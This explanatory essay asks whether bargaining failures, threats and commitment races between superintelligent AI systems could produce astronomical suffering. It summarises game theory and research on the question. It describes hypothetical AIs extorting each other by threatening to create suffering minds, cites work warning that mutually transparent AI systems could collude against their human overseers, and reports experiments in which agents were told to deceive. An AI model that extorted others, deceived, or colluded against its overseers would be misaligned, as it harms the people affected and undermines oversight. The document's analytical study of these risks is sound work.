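# Would conflict between superintelligent systems cause astronomical suffering? The skeptical arguments and the replies

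## How is conflict between AI systems supposed to cause astronomical suffering?

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a cosmic scale, far exceeding all the suffering that has occurred on Earth so far. Much of the research on s-risks concerns artificial intelligence, and a good part of that concerns conflict. The fear is that superintelligent systems (AI systems far more capable than humans at nearly everything) will have different goals, threaten one another with creating vast suffering, and sometimes carry out the threats. Skeptics reply that such capable systems would nearly always find a better alternative to conflict.

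The suffering could be astronomical because a civilization that spread through space could contain an enormous number of minds. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite estimates that a single star could support 10^25 minds and that humanity could eventually colonize tens of millions of galaxies. Most of those minds would be digital, and philosophers disagree about whether digital minds could suffer. If they can, and one in a million around one such star lived in torment, 10^19 minds would be suffering, more than a billion times the number of people alive today. A civilization could therefore be happy on the whole and still contain astronomical suffering. Sotala and Gloor distinguish this from a "net suffering outcome", in which miserable lives outnumber happy ones. Conflict between AI systems could cause astronomical suffering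 without a net suffering outcome, for example if threats were carried out in a small part of a flourishing universe.

### Side effects and deliberate harm

Most large-scale suffering that humans have caused was a by-product of something else. Factory farms kill about 70 billion land animals a year because people want cheap meat, and hardly anyone involved wants the animals to suffer. *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (DiGiovanni, 2023) calls s-risks of this sort "incidental." For example, a future civilization might run on the labor of digital workers whose design happens to involve pain, or might simulate the evolution of life in such detail that the simulated animals feel what real ones feel. "Natural" s-risks involve no agent, as when wild animals suffer on planets that nobody has visited.

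"Agential" s-risks are those that somebody brings about on purpose. A dictator with advanced technology might do so out of sadism or vengeance. Conflict between AI systems also counts as agential. According to DiGiovanni, AIs that fail to reach a compromise may create something bad "as a strategic tactic" even though none of them wants harm for its own sake.

Whether suffering is a by-product or a means of coercion affects what would prevent it. If it is a by-product, a more efficient painless method would remove it, as cultured meat might one day end factory farming. An agent that creates suffering to pressure someone has no use for a painless method, because the threat depends on the pain. Such an agent may be indifferent to suffering itself, as long as the agent it threatens is not.

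### The steps from a dispute to a catastrophe

In the conflict pathway, disputes between powerful AI systems lead to threats, and the threats lead to suffering on an astronomical scale. This requires more than one powerful agent, because a single system that controlled everything, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, would have no rival within reach to threaten. Suppose two systems, A and B, each hold large resources and want to settle the same cluster of galaxies. B regards suffering as very bad, perhaps because its designers gave it humane values, while A is indifferent to it.

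A, the threatener, can now tell B, the target, that it will create an enormous number of suffering minds unless B drops its claim. A threat here is a declared intention or commitment to do something bad by another agent's values unless that agent does what the threatener wants. If B gives in, A gets the galaxies and the suffering never happens. The suffering happens only if B refuses, which it might do because it thinks A is bluffing, has a standing rule against giving in to threats, or has already committed itself to a demand of its own.

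Then A has to carry out the threat, which seems odd because, once B has refused, creating the minds uses up A's resources and gains it nothing in this dispute. A would still do it if it had bound itself beforehand and could not back out, or if it wanted later targets to take its threats seriously. The executed threat counts as an s-risk only if A also acts on a vast scale, and the whole chain fails if any step does.

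B is exposed to this particular threat because it cares about suffering. Sotala and Gloor identified the problem in one of the safety measures they proposed, a simple fallback goal that an AI system would adopt if its main goal failed certain safety checks. They warned that if the fallback goal were to reduce suffering, which looks like a natural choice, any other superintelligences would have an incentive to create suffering in order to coerce the system that held it.

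### Conflict, commitment and extortion

Two heirs who fight over a house in court until legal fees have eaten most of its value would both have preferred to split it evenly at the start. Economists call such an outcome inefficient. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), uses this idea to define costly conflict as conflict in which every party prefers some other outcome that they could have reached. A threat that A carries out against B normally fits the definition. A has spent resources on something it does not want, B sees the thing it most wanted to prevent, and both would have preferred to divide the galaxies. The exception is an agent that likes hurting its rival, or that would rather punish forever than settle. Clifton considers cases in which an agent loses nothing at all from conflict "prima facie quite unlikely".

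An agent makes a credible commitment when it binds its own future conduct in a way that others have good reason to believe. A customer might doubt a builder who only promises to finish by June, but can plan around the date if the builder signs a contract with a heavy penalty for each week of delay. AI systems may have much stronger ways to make commitments credible than people do. They could let a rival inspect copies of themselves, or hand a decision to a successor system built to follow fixed instructions that others can audit. This ability makes both peace treaties and threats more believable, and Clifton points out that more credible commitments could embolden agents to commit to threats more often.

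Extortion means demanding a concession by committing to a harm that the threatener would otherwise have no reason to cause. If a neighbor offers to rent out her parking space, that is a trade, and anyone who declines is no worse off than before. If she says she will call the police unless the 3 a.m. drumming stops, that is a warning, because she wants to sleep and would have reason to call even if announcing it changed nothing. If she says she will smash a car window unless she gets fifty dollars, that is extortion, because breaking the window is useful to her only as a way to get the money.

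In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of the research institute Forethought contrast threats with ordinary trade using two characters, Alice and Bob. Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not, so Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources. Unlike in an ordinary trade, Bob will probably regard the world as worse than if Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives in.

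The line between extortion and hard bargaining is less clear in practice. Alice could also threaten to withhold something good that she could easily provide, which resembles both. In a footnote to *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill say that they worry less about this kind of threat, because causing harm generally puts more pressure on the target for the same sacrifice by the threatener. They add that existing law punishes many threats and recognizes duress, where somebody enters a contract unwillingly, but doesn't prohibit every threat that would destroy value. They take this as a sign that an objective line may be very hard to draw.

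The game of Chicken shows how agents who all want to avoid a disaster can still end up in one. Two drivers speed toward each other on a narrow road. Each wants the other to swerve, but would much rather swerve than crash. The payoffs below are illustrative, with the first driver's listed first.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
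| **First driver goes straight** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If the first driver thinks the second will swerve with probability *p*, going straight is worth 11*p* − 10 on average and swerving is worth *p* − 1, so going straight is better whenever *p* is above 0.9. If both drivers are more than 90% confident that the other will swerve, both will sensibly go straight, and they will crash. A driver can win by visibly committing to go straight, for example by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, provided that the other driver sees this in time and can still steer. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, neither can prevent the collision. In a dispute over a threat, going straight corresponds to a binding threat on one side and a binding refusal on the other.

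### How the worry developed

Sotala and Gloor's paper, written at the Foundational Research Institute in Berlin (later the Center on Long-Term Risk), covers extortion in essentially one sentence. It lists extortion among several ways that "mind crime", Bostrom's term for an AI system's mistreatment of minds it simulates, could come about. In this scenario, a superintelligence in conflict with an actor that disvalues suffering creates large numbers of suffering minds to extort that actor.

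Carl Shulman suggested in 2012 that civilizations might build matter optimized for pleasure or for suffering, and that even a weak benevolent bias would then lead to more happiness than suffering overall. Sotala and Gloor accepted that this makes a future with more suffering than happiness less likely. But they argued that if optimized suffering is possible, someone may create it to extort agents who care about suffering, which makes astronomical suffering more likely. They did not estimate how often this would happen, but recommended research on extortion in economics, game theory and decision theory.

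DiGiovanni's guide contains a fuller argument for the conflict route. DiGiovanni concedes to the skeptics that an AI system that might cause this kind of s-risk has an incentive to avoid it, since all parties are worse off afterward. But human states have the same incentive to avoid wars and fight them anyway, for reasons that political scientists have studied at length. DiGiovanni argues that those reasons would also apply to superhuman AIs to the extent that they behave like the rational actors of game theory. DiGiovanni also thinks that alignment, or making AI systems do what their designers intend, is neither necessary nor sufficient for preventing s-risks from AI.

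Moorhouse and MacAskill examine whether groups with different values, including humans, could reach an excellent future by trading with one another through superintelligent delegates. They are fairly hopeful about trade, but treat threats as a main reason that hope might fail. They argue that even small risks of executed threats can greatly reduce the expected value of such a future, because bad things may count for more than good things. Some moral views give suffering extra weight, and others limit how good the world can be but not how bad it can get. Some bad things may also take fewer resources to produce than any good that would make up for them. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that threats could make these futures worse than extinction. They see a loss even if every target gives in, since people with good values may be less willing to make threats and could lose most of their resources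 to those who do.

The arguments above cover how the pathway could work and why it would matter in much more detail than how often it would happen, partly because so little has been published. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe public writing on threats as "very limited" and name only two earlier discussions, one by Jesse Clifton and one by Tobias Baumann. They say that researchers are reluctant to share their work widely because learning about the subject can itself make threats more likely. They also admit that they have not looked into the issue closely themselves. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) notes that much of its research on when and how to intervene against s-risks remains non-public. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether a gap in the published case has been filled in private.

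### What skeptics and proponents disagree about

Skeptics have four main arguments. Capable agents would bargain, because both sides have reason to settle a fight that would leave them both worse off. A threat that works need not be carried out, so even a world full of successful extortion might contain little of the threatened suffering. An agent that reliably refuses to give in to threats gives others no reason to threaten it. Finally, suffering may be a poor thing to threaten, since the threat moves only those who care about suffering, and causing it would use up the threatener's resources.

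People who worry about such conflict accept much of this. Clifton lists advanced AI systems' ability to reveal information and make binding promises as a reason for optimism, and then asks where it might fall short. DiGiovanni considers the worst s-risks much less likely than human extinction. General reasons for doubt, according to DiGiovanni, include that there is no direct evidence for s-risks and that most intelligent agents have goals other than increasing suffering.

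The clearest concession comes from DiGiovanni, who agrees in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) that AIs advanced enough to cause a catastrophe will probably adopt safe Pareto improvements without anyone's help. The Center on Long-Term Risk now puts much of its effort into these changes to how agents bargain, which leave every party at least as well off however the original bargaining would have gone. For instance, two AIs might agree that if their talks break down, they will simulate a war and honor the result instead of fighting a real one. But DiGiovanni calls the adoption of such methods "arguably not overwhelmingly likely". AI systems, or the humans still directing them, might make crude commitments early on that rule the better methods out, and general progress in AI might not bring careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways to bargain. The agenda gives no figure for the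 chance of such a failure. DiGiovanni argues that the problem is worth working on because of how much a catastrophic conflict could destroy.

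## Would superintelligent agents bargain instead of fighting?

A war between AI systems would waste resources that both sides could have used. Skeptics of the conflict pathway therefore expect superintelligent systems to settle, and to be better than any human government at finding terms that both sides prefer to fighting.

The political scientist James Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that, under fairly weak assumptions, there are peaceful settlements both sides prefer to war. Let *p* be the chance that side A would win a war over some territory, and let *a* and *b* be the costs of fighting to A and B, as fractions of the territory's value. War is then worth *p* − *a* to A on average, so A prefers any larger share to fighting. B prefers any split that gives A less than *p* + *b*. Fearon calls the gap between these two numbers the bargaining range. Its width is *a*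 + *b*, the total cost of the war, so some peaceful split is better for both sides whenever fighting costs them anything.

The case for bargaining seems especially strong when the threat is to cause suffering. A target that cares about suffering would be far worse off if the threatener carried out its threat, so a very wide range of deals would be better than conflict. On this argument, the worst conflicts should also have the most room for a settlement.

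Fearon's proof needs three assumptions. Both sides must understand that there is one true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. Neither side can prefer an even chance of winning the whole prize or nothing to a guaranteed half. And they must be able to divide the prize. Fearon thinks governments can usually get around an indivisible prize by paying each other, bringing in other issues or drawing lots. He notes that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts and avoid internal wars. Two superintelligences that both wanted the same cluster of galaxies could draw a boundary through it.

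### Why rational parties fight anyway

Governments have the same reasons to settle, and they still go to war. Some leaders are irrational, and some leave other people to bear the losses from their wars. Fearon set both explanations aside and asked why a rational leader who took all the losses into account might still fight. He found two answers most convincing. Each side may have private information that it has an incentive to misrepresent, and the sides may be unable to make binding promises.

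An invented example shows how private information can lead to war. A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and fighting would cost each of them 10. B wins with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. War is worth 60 to a strong B and 20 to A, so both would prefer any split that gives B between 60 and 80. With a weak B, the range runs from 20 to 40. B knows its own strength but A doesn't, and A can make only one offer, which B either accepts or answers with war. (Assume that B accepts if it is indifferent.)

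| A's offer to B | If B is weak | If B is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | B accepts, A keeps 40 | B accepts, A keeps 40 |
| 20 | B accepts, A keeps 80 | B fights, A gets 20 on average |

If A thinks B is weak with probability *q*, the low offer is worth 80*q* + 20(1 − *q*), or 20 + 60*q*, to A. That is more than 40 whenever *q* is above one third. If A is 80% sure that B is weak, it will therefore offer 20, for an average payoff of 68, and will end up at war one time in five. A has reasoned correctly and knows that there is a deal both sides prefer to war, but it doesn't know which deal that is.

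Higher costs make A more careful. If fighting cost each side 30 instead of 10, A would gamble only if it were more than 60% sure that B was weak. This supports the skeptic's view that very destructive conflicts should be rarer, but A would still take the risk if it were confident enough.

B could try to prevent the war by announcing that it is strong. But a weak B would gain 40 by making the same announcement, so A has no reason to believe it. Fearon found this problem in the weeks before the First World War. On July 21, 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. The German leadership discounted such statements, and the secretary of state, Jagow, had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg." Mobilizing troops is more convincing than talk because a state unwilling to fight might not dare to do it,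 but it is convincing partly because it makes war more likely.

The other cause, the inability to make binding promises, can produce a war even when neither side has secrets. Suppose B will soon become much stronger than A. B would like to promise not to use its new strength to take everything, but A can see that B will have no reason to keep the promise later. A may then prefer to attack while it still has a chance of winning. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to countries racing to build superintelligence, treats this as the more serious of the two causes and argues that it creates a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before any country succeeds.

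### How AI systems could prove their strength and keep their promises

The skeptic can accept all of this and still expect superintelligent systems to avoid war, because both causes depend on limits that governments have and such systems might not. If B could prove its strength, A would offer 60 to a strong B and 20 to a weak one, and there would be no war. B would be no worse off than before, and A would keep 40 against a strong B instead of getting 20 from a war.

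If B is able to prove its strength, A can sometimes infer how strong B is even when B offers no proof. Suppose A offers slightly more than 60 to any B that proves it is strong. Every strong B will then do so, and A can conclude that a B that stays silent is weak. Economists call this unraveling. With more than two levels of strength, it works from the top down, because agents at each level have a reason to distinguish themselves from those below.

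However, an agent that proves its strength may also reveal its weaknesses. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) describes a country whose army has a weak point in one of two places. A foreign inspector assessing the army would also learn where the weak point was, and the rival could then attack it. A strong country might therefore refuse inspection and fight instead. An AI system could have the same problem if it could prove its strength only by handing over its source code or its full neural network, since a rival might find something to exploit.

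Their solution is conditional disclosure, in which an agent reveals its information only to a counterpart that has already committed to an acceptable deal. In the example with the prize of 100, B would open itself to inspection only if A had committed to give a strong B, say, 65 and not to exploit any weakness the inspection revealed. AI systems might do this by putting copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies could read each other's full code, work out what each side had committed to, and report only the agreed facts to the originals. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents.

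The promises could be computer programs. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. One of the games was the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If both players submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against any other program, both programs cooperate. A player who switched to a different program would cause the other side to defect, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

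Requiring an exact copy is fragile, because a single extra space in the code would end the cooperation. One alternative is a program that defects unless it can find a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Andrew Critch and colleagues proved that two such programs cooperate if the maximum length is large enough, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. Another kind of program cooperates outright with some small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does. The small probability stops two such programs from simulating each other forever.

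*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) covers games with two players, a finite number of moves and no private information. It proves that for any such game there is a set of commitment devices that lets the players reach, in equilibrium, every possible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure against a hostile opponent. Each player can still choose to play without committing.

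For example, in one of their games, each player gets 2 if both fight. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, neither gets anything. Without commitments, fighting is better for each player whatever the other does, so both fight and get 2. With commitments, each player submits a device that specifies a lottery, a fallback move and a secret random number between 0 and 1. If both specify the same 50–50 lottery, the devices add the two numbers, drop any whole part and use the remainder to decide who gives way. Neither player can bias the result alone, and each gets 5 on average. If the lotteries differ, each device plays its fallback move, which is to fight.

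DiGiovanni and Clifton extended the result to players with private information. They proved that players who can make conditional commitments and conditional disclosures can sustain any efficient outcome in which each expects, given what it knows, to do at least as well as it could ensure if the others tried to punish it. Such commitments could prevent the war in the hidden weak point example. But the theorem assumes that the players start from the same probabilities, that nobody can fake a disclosure, that commitments hold, and that everyone trusts a shared source of random numbers.

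These theorems show that a peaceful equilibrium exists, but they don't show that agents would find it. In the game above, an agreement that gives one player 8 and the other 2 on average is also an equilibrium, and so is every split in between. Kalai and colleagues accept that the players would need "a high degree of coordination" to choose among so many equilibria, though they think talking beforehand would often help.

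DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe a program that would carry out their scheme by simulating the other programs, but it requires demanding assumptions. The programs must not be able to tell whether they are in a simulation, since one that could tell might cooperate there and defect in the real game. Each must also convince the others that the code it has shown them will control its behavior. DiGiovanni and Clifton call their framework an idealized standard that no current human institution or AI system meets. They add that AI systems trained separately may not be able to understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate.

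Superintelligent systems could also avoid relying on promises by giving up control. In what Clifton calls a "value handshake", two systems build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. If both then handed over their resources, neither could break the treaty when the balance of power shifted, since the successor would hold the power. The political scientist Allan Dafoe coined the name "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the general idea that sufficiently advanced AI systems will be extremely good at cooperating with one another. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what humans can.)

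### Experiments with programs that read each other

Researchers have started to test parts of this with today's language models. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models read 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and hid the programs' telltale names, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a random string. The models did worse on programs that made random choices.

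In another experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each of ten runs had ten stages, and before each stage an agent could read its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. The researchers told some agents only to maximize their score, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive whenever it helped. The deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation, but they didn't score substantially more than their opponents. This mildly supports the skeptic, because it suggests that readable code makes deception less effective.

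Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, studied formal programs instead of language models. They formalized the theory of programs that prove facts about each other in Lean, a proof-checking language, and varied how much each program could learn about its opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and led to more cooperation in a simulation of evolution where higher-scoring programs spread. Duclaux and colleagues also see this as a danger, because AI systems that cooperate easily could collude against their human overseers.

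Other experiments are less favorable to the skeptic. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite an earlier study in which agents trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards, failed to settle on cooperation even though they were transparent to each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a 2017 experiment by Mike Lewis and colleagues on negotiation with private information. In negotiations with people, an agent trained by reinforcement learning failed to reach agreement more often than one trained to imitate human negotiators, which suggests that training a system to get good deals can make it less likely to reach agreement.

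None of these results bears strongly on superintelligence. The error rate of o4-mini matters little, because much stronger models have appeared since. More importantly, the experiments exclude most of the conditions that make war between rational parties possible. The players in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games knew the payoffs and had no hidden military strength to bluff about. The researchers also guaranteed that the submitted code would control play. Two rival superintelligences would have to verify for themselves that the system they inspected was the one in control, and that system might be a vast neural network instead of a short script.

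### Why capability might not be enough

*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) examines whether advanced AI systems would still need help to avoid conflict. In the part on the causes of conflict, Clifton adds miscoordination to Fearon's two main causes, private information and the inability to commit. Fearon assumed that parties with a good equilibrium available would coordinate on one, while Clifton assumes only that each party does what seems best given its beliefs about the others. Clifton also gives three reasons why Fearon's two causes might persist among AI systems.

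One obstacle to transparency is time pressure early in an AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Suppose several AI systems are developing at once and can't inspect one another's inner workings. Each could design a more transparent successor, but if this is slow and difficult, a system that tried might fall behind rivals that spent the time gaining power. Even if every system preferred that all of them be transparent, each might still not want to go first.

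An early system might also be able to start a devastating war long before it could design a successor, inspect a rival's code or foresee its own disputes. It would then be little better than a human government at solving these problems.

Both of these reasons apply mainly to the early period, but the conflict pathway requires harm on an astronomical scale. Systems able to fill galaxies with suffering minds would probably have had plenty of time to learn how to make treaties. The early period could still matter if systems made commitments then that they could not later undo, or if an early war decided which kinds of systems survived. Otherwise, time pressure and the order in which capabilities develop explain how AI systems could start a terrible war, but not why they would cause astronomical suffering much later.

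The third reason, computational limits, could apply at any time. Clifton imagines two complex civilizations in the far future whose willingness to fight depends on so many details that the only way to predict it is to run simulations that require a lot of computation. Each might also be unable to check that the other had disclosed everything.

The skeptic can answer that a rough estimate is often enough. Suppose that, in the example with the prize of 100, inspection narrows B's possible chances of winning from 0.3 or 0.7 to 0.48 or 0.52. A would then gamble on the lower offer only if it were more than 83% sure that B was the weaker type, because it would be risking a war to gain just 4. Partial disclosure can therefore prevent many wars, provided that the remaining uncertainty is small compared with the cost of fighting.

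Better information helps less if the agents have what Clifton calls conflict-prone preferences, such as spite, unforgivingness and a taste for risk. Suppose a strong B dislikes each unit that A gets half as much as it likes a unit of its own. The least that B will accept then rises from 60 to about 67, and the bargaining range shrinks from 20 to about 13. If A is equally spiteful, the range shrinks to about 7. A deal is still possible, but fewer deals are acceptable to both agents, and they have less to lose by failing to agree.

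Such preferences could come from training. If developers select the agents that do best relative to their opponents, an agent can gain by hurting a rival even if it does somewhat worse itself. Biologists have proposed a similar explanation for the evolution of spite. An AI system could also learn spite by misreading people. Negotiators often assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss, and a system that saw them reject good deals for this reason could conclude that they enjoy harming each other. Both mechanisms are plausible, but Clifton doesn't estimate how strong the resulting preferences would be. In the example, moderate spite makes war more tempting but not inevitable.

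Perfect disclosure and commitment might remove the problems of information and trust altogether, but Clifton argues that a small improvement in either could increase the losses from conflict. This is Clifton's most difficult point for the skeptic, and Clifton reports that unpublished game-theoretic modeling at the Center on Long-Term Risk supports it.

A second invented example shows how this could happen. A threatens many targets with a harm of 100 each and demands a concession from each. The targets' losses from conceding are spread evenly between 0 and 100. They know that A will carry out a refused threat with probability *r*, so each gives in if its loss from conceding is less than 100*r*, the expected harm of refusing. A fraction *r* of them therefore give in and 1 − *r* refuse, and A carries out *r*(1 − *r*) of all its threats. When *r* is 0.1, that is 9%, because most targets refuse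 but A is usually bluffing. When *r* is 0.5, it is 25%. Beyond that the share falls, to 9% at *r* = 0.9, and reaches zero only at *r* = 1, when A's commitments are perfectly credible and everyone gives in.

AI systems might pass quickly through the dangerous middle stage, when they can verify each other's commitments only imperfectly, or they might stay there if perfect verification is impossible. Even if their commitments were perfectly credible, one cause of conflict would remain because, as Clifton points out, agents will sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to.

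## Could they still bind themselves to incompatible demands?

Suppose two AI systems have overcome both of Fearon's main causes of war because each can prove any fact about itself and make promises it cannot break. They still have to pick one of the many deals that both prefer to fighting, and these abilities don't determine which one.

Suppose A and B are dividing 100 star systems. A can use all of them, B can use only 50, and both know this. If they fight, neither gets any. Economists have several rules for a fair split. The Nash bargaining solution picks the split with the largest product of the two sides' gains, which here gives each side 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for, which gives A about 67 and B about 33. Both rules treat the parties alike, and each side can sincerely think that the rule that favors it is the fair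 one. But if A binds itself to accept no less than 67 and B binds itself to accept no less than 50, their commitments are incompatible, because together they require 117 star systems and there are only 100.

DiGiovanni distinguishes such bargaining problems from collective action problems. In a collective action problem, everyone wants the same outcome and lacks only a way to reach it. The Prisoner's Dilemma is an example, and conditional promises to cooperate solve it. In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni defines a bargaining problem as one in which the agents have different preferences over the efficient outcomes, meaning those in which nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. A promise to cooperate doesn't help much if the agents disagree about which outcome to cooperate on.

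It is also less obvious that greater intelligence would help. Martín Soto, who has worked on the theory of rational choice for AI, argues in the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that an AI system that keeps improving will eventually beat any human at Go but will not get better at beating a copy of itself. As agents become smarter, they find more reliable ways to coordinate, but also cleverer ways to get a slightly larger share for themselves. Soto accepts that coordination might improve faster, but considers this an extra assumption that skeptics need to defend.

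### Gambles that make sense beforehand

Skeptics often point out that conflict leaves both sides worse off than a deal would have. DiGiovanni replies that this judges the outcome afterward (*ex post*), while agents have to choose based on what they believe beforehand (*ex ante*). A choice can be the best one given those beliefs and still lead to an outcome that everyone regrets.

Suppose A and B are bargaining over a prize worth 100, and both get nothing if talks fail. A thinks there is a 90% chance that B will give way to any demand and a 10% chance that B will insist on exactly half. Demanding 50 would get A 50 for certain, while demanding 80 would get it 72 on average, so A binds itself to demand 80. If B has the same beliefs about A, it also binds itself to demand 80, and both get nothing.

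The gamble is worth taking whenever A is more than 62.5% sure that B will give way. If a breakdown gave A a payoff of −100 instead of 0, A would have to be more than 83% sure. But the prospect of greater destruction makes agents more careful only if they care about it. An agent that is indifferent to suffering would not count the suffering it had threatened to create as a loss, though it would count the resources used to create it.

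In Fearon's account, a side gambles because its opponent is hiding information. Here, A might be able to find out what B has committed to and still prefer to commit without checking. If A always checks B's demand first and then chooses its best response, B can demand 80 and A will settle for 20. So each side has a reason to fix its own demand before it learns the other's. Inspection and disclosure help with private information, but they don't remove this reason.

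DiGiovanni's research agenda describes how two AIs could bind themselves to incompatible demands. Each can build a successor that is locked into demanding 60% of some resource, and both may do so before either can verify what the other has done. To avoid this, each AI could demand 60% unless it discovers that the other has made an incompatible commitment. But an AI might leave out this exception because it expects that a rival who saw it would demand more.

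Two agents who both demand 80 are not in a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's choice is the best reply to what the others do. The theorems on commitment devices concern equilibria, but agents with mistaken beliefs about each other may not reach one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) relaxes several assumptions of the work on programs that read each other, and its model does not imply that agents will play a Nash equilibrium.

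DiGiovanni does not expect extreme demands to be normal, because they are riskier than even splits, which more kinds of agents will accept. DiGiovanni also thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but disagrees with the skeptics about how confident anyone can be of this, given how much the values and starting beliefs of AI systems might differ from those of humans.

### The commitment races problem

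The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that the advantage of moving first could push agents to bind themselves far too early. The argument concerns what Kokotajlo calls consequentialists, agents that choose actions only by their expected results. They don't care, for example, whether someone deliberately left them with bad options.

Such agents are "bullies", because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. They are also "cowards", because once they face a credible threat, giving in usually has better results than resisting. Concern for reputation can stop them from giving in when the stakes are small, as when a child refuses to hand over lunch money for fear of being robbed every day, but it may not when the stakes are high enough. An agent that commits first can therefore largely control one that commits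 later, so every agent wants to be first. The quickest way is to commit before thinking very much. If two agents do this without knowing about each other, they may commit themselves to a disastrous outcome.

An agent moves "first" if the others learn of its commitment before making their own, even if they learn of it only by predicting it. A consequentialist gives way to whatever commitments it has learned about so far. Suppose A is switched on in 2050 and spends a year working out what kinds of AI systems it might meet. It correctly predicts that B, which won't be built until 2100, will demand 80% of everything and never back down. If A has made no commitment of its own by then, its best response is to plan on getting 20%. B has moved first, even though it doesn't exist yet. A could have avoided this by committing before it thought about B, so it had a reason to avoid thinking about other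 agents until it had committed.

Kokotajlo illustrates the danger with two AI systems that both mean to defend themselves. Each thinks briefly about game theory and then alters its own code so that it will resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. One regards any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other sets the threshold at the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, these commitments force them into all-out war. By then they may be very good at making treaties, but they committed themselves before they had that skill.

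But a commitment influences only those who know about it. In Chicken, a driver can wear a blindfold, and then the other driver gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel. Kokotajlo replies that wearing the blindfold is itself a kind of commitment, to act on one's existing guess about the other driver. If both drivers put on blindfolds because each expects the other to swerve, they crash.

Threats and damaging fights are also fairly rare in human society, which might suggest that AI systems would avoid them too. Kokotajlo replies that people find it very hard to bind themselves to lifelong revenge, while an AI system might only need to change its code. Some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against than any human, and may not expect to meet others who would punish them for bullying. Kokotajlo claims only that the stakes justify much more work on preventing disastrous commitments,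 not that such commitments are the default outcome.

### Acting as one would have chosen to

One proposed solution is for agents to be updateless, meaning they follow the policy they would have chosen before learning certain facts. Soto explains the idea with a bet on a fair coin. On heads, the person running the bet asks you for $100. On tails, they give you $1,000, but only if they predict that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being someone who would pay is worth $450 on average. Once you have seen heads, paying only loses you $100. An updateless agent pays anyway, because it follows the policy that looked best before the toss.

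It does this without binding itself in advance, so it seems to have no need to race. Such an agent could study bargaining for a thousand years and then do whatever a wiser version of its younger self would have committed to. DiGiovanni agrees that this could prevent merely careless commitments, such as one made by an agent that had never considered the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

However, the agent would still ignore any fact that would weaken its position if acted on, including the other side's demand. Two updateless agents would each choose a demand as though they did not know the other's. DiGiovanni and Soto both conclude that this leaves the agents in a simultaneous game of Chicken. Each has reason to go straight if it starts out believing that the other will probably swerve, and their starting beliefs are not guaranteed to agree.

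Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, objected to Soto's article that a rational updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it will respond to each fact as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the agent still has to decide in advance which facts its actions will depend on. If they depend on the other side's behavior, the agent can avoid a crash but may be exploited, whereas ignoring that behavior prevents this kind of exploitation but may lead to a crash. No rule for choosing between these policies is right for every set of starting beliefs. The agent also can't look at all the facts and then decide which to use, because that decision would depend on what it had seen.

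Competition might weed out stubborn agents that stake everything on their early beliefs, like gamblers who bet too much on each hand. More flexible agents might last longer, but Soto notes that they might also lose most of their resources to exploiters, so it is unclear which kind would survive. He thinks it unlikely (below 50%) that most superintelligences could easily reach efficient deals with one another from the outset without falling into commitment races. This is a personal judgment, and an inefficient deal can still be far from a war that creates astronomical suffering.

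### Would only foolish agents race?

Yudkowsky's main argument is that commitment races happen only among agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. He thinks a sensible agent would accept an unfair demand just rarely enough that making it gives no advantage. It would treat the demand the same way whether the opponent made it early or late, and whether the opponent was simpler or more sophisticated. An opponent that expected this would gain nothing by committing before it had thought things through.

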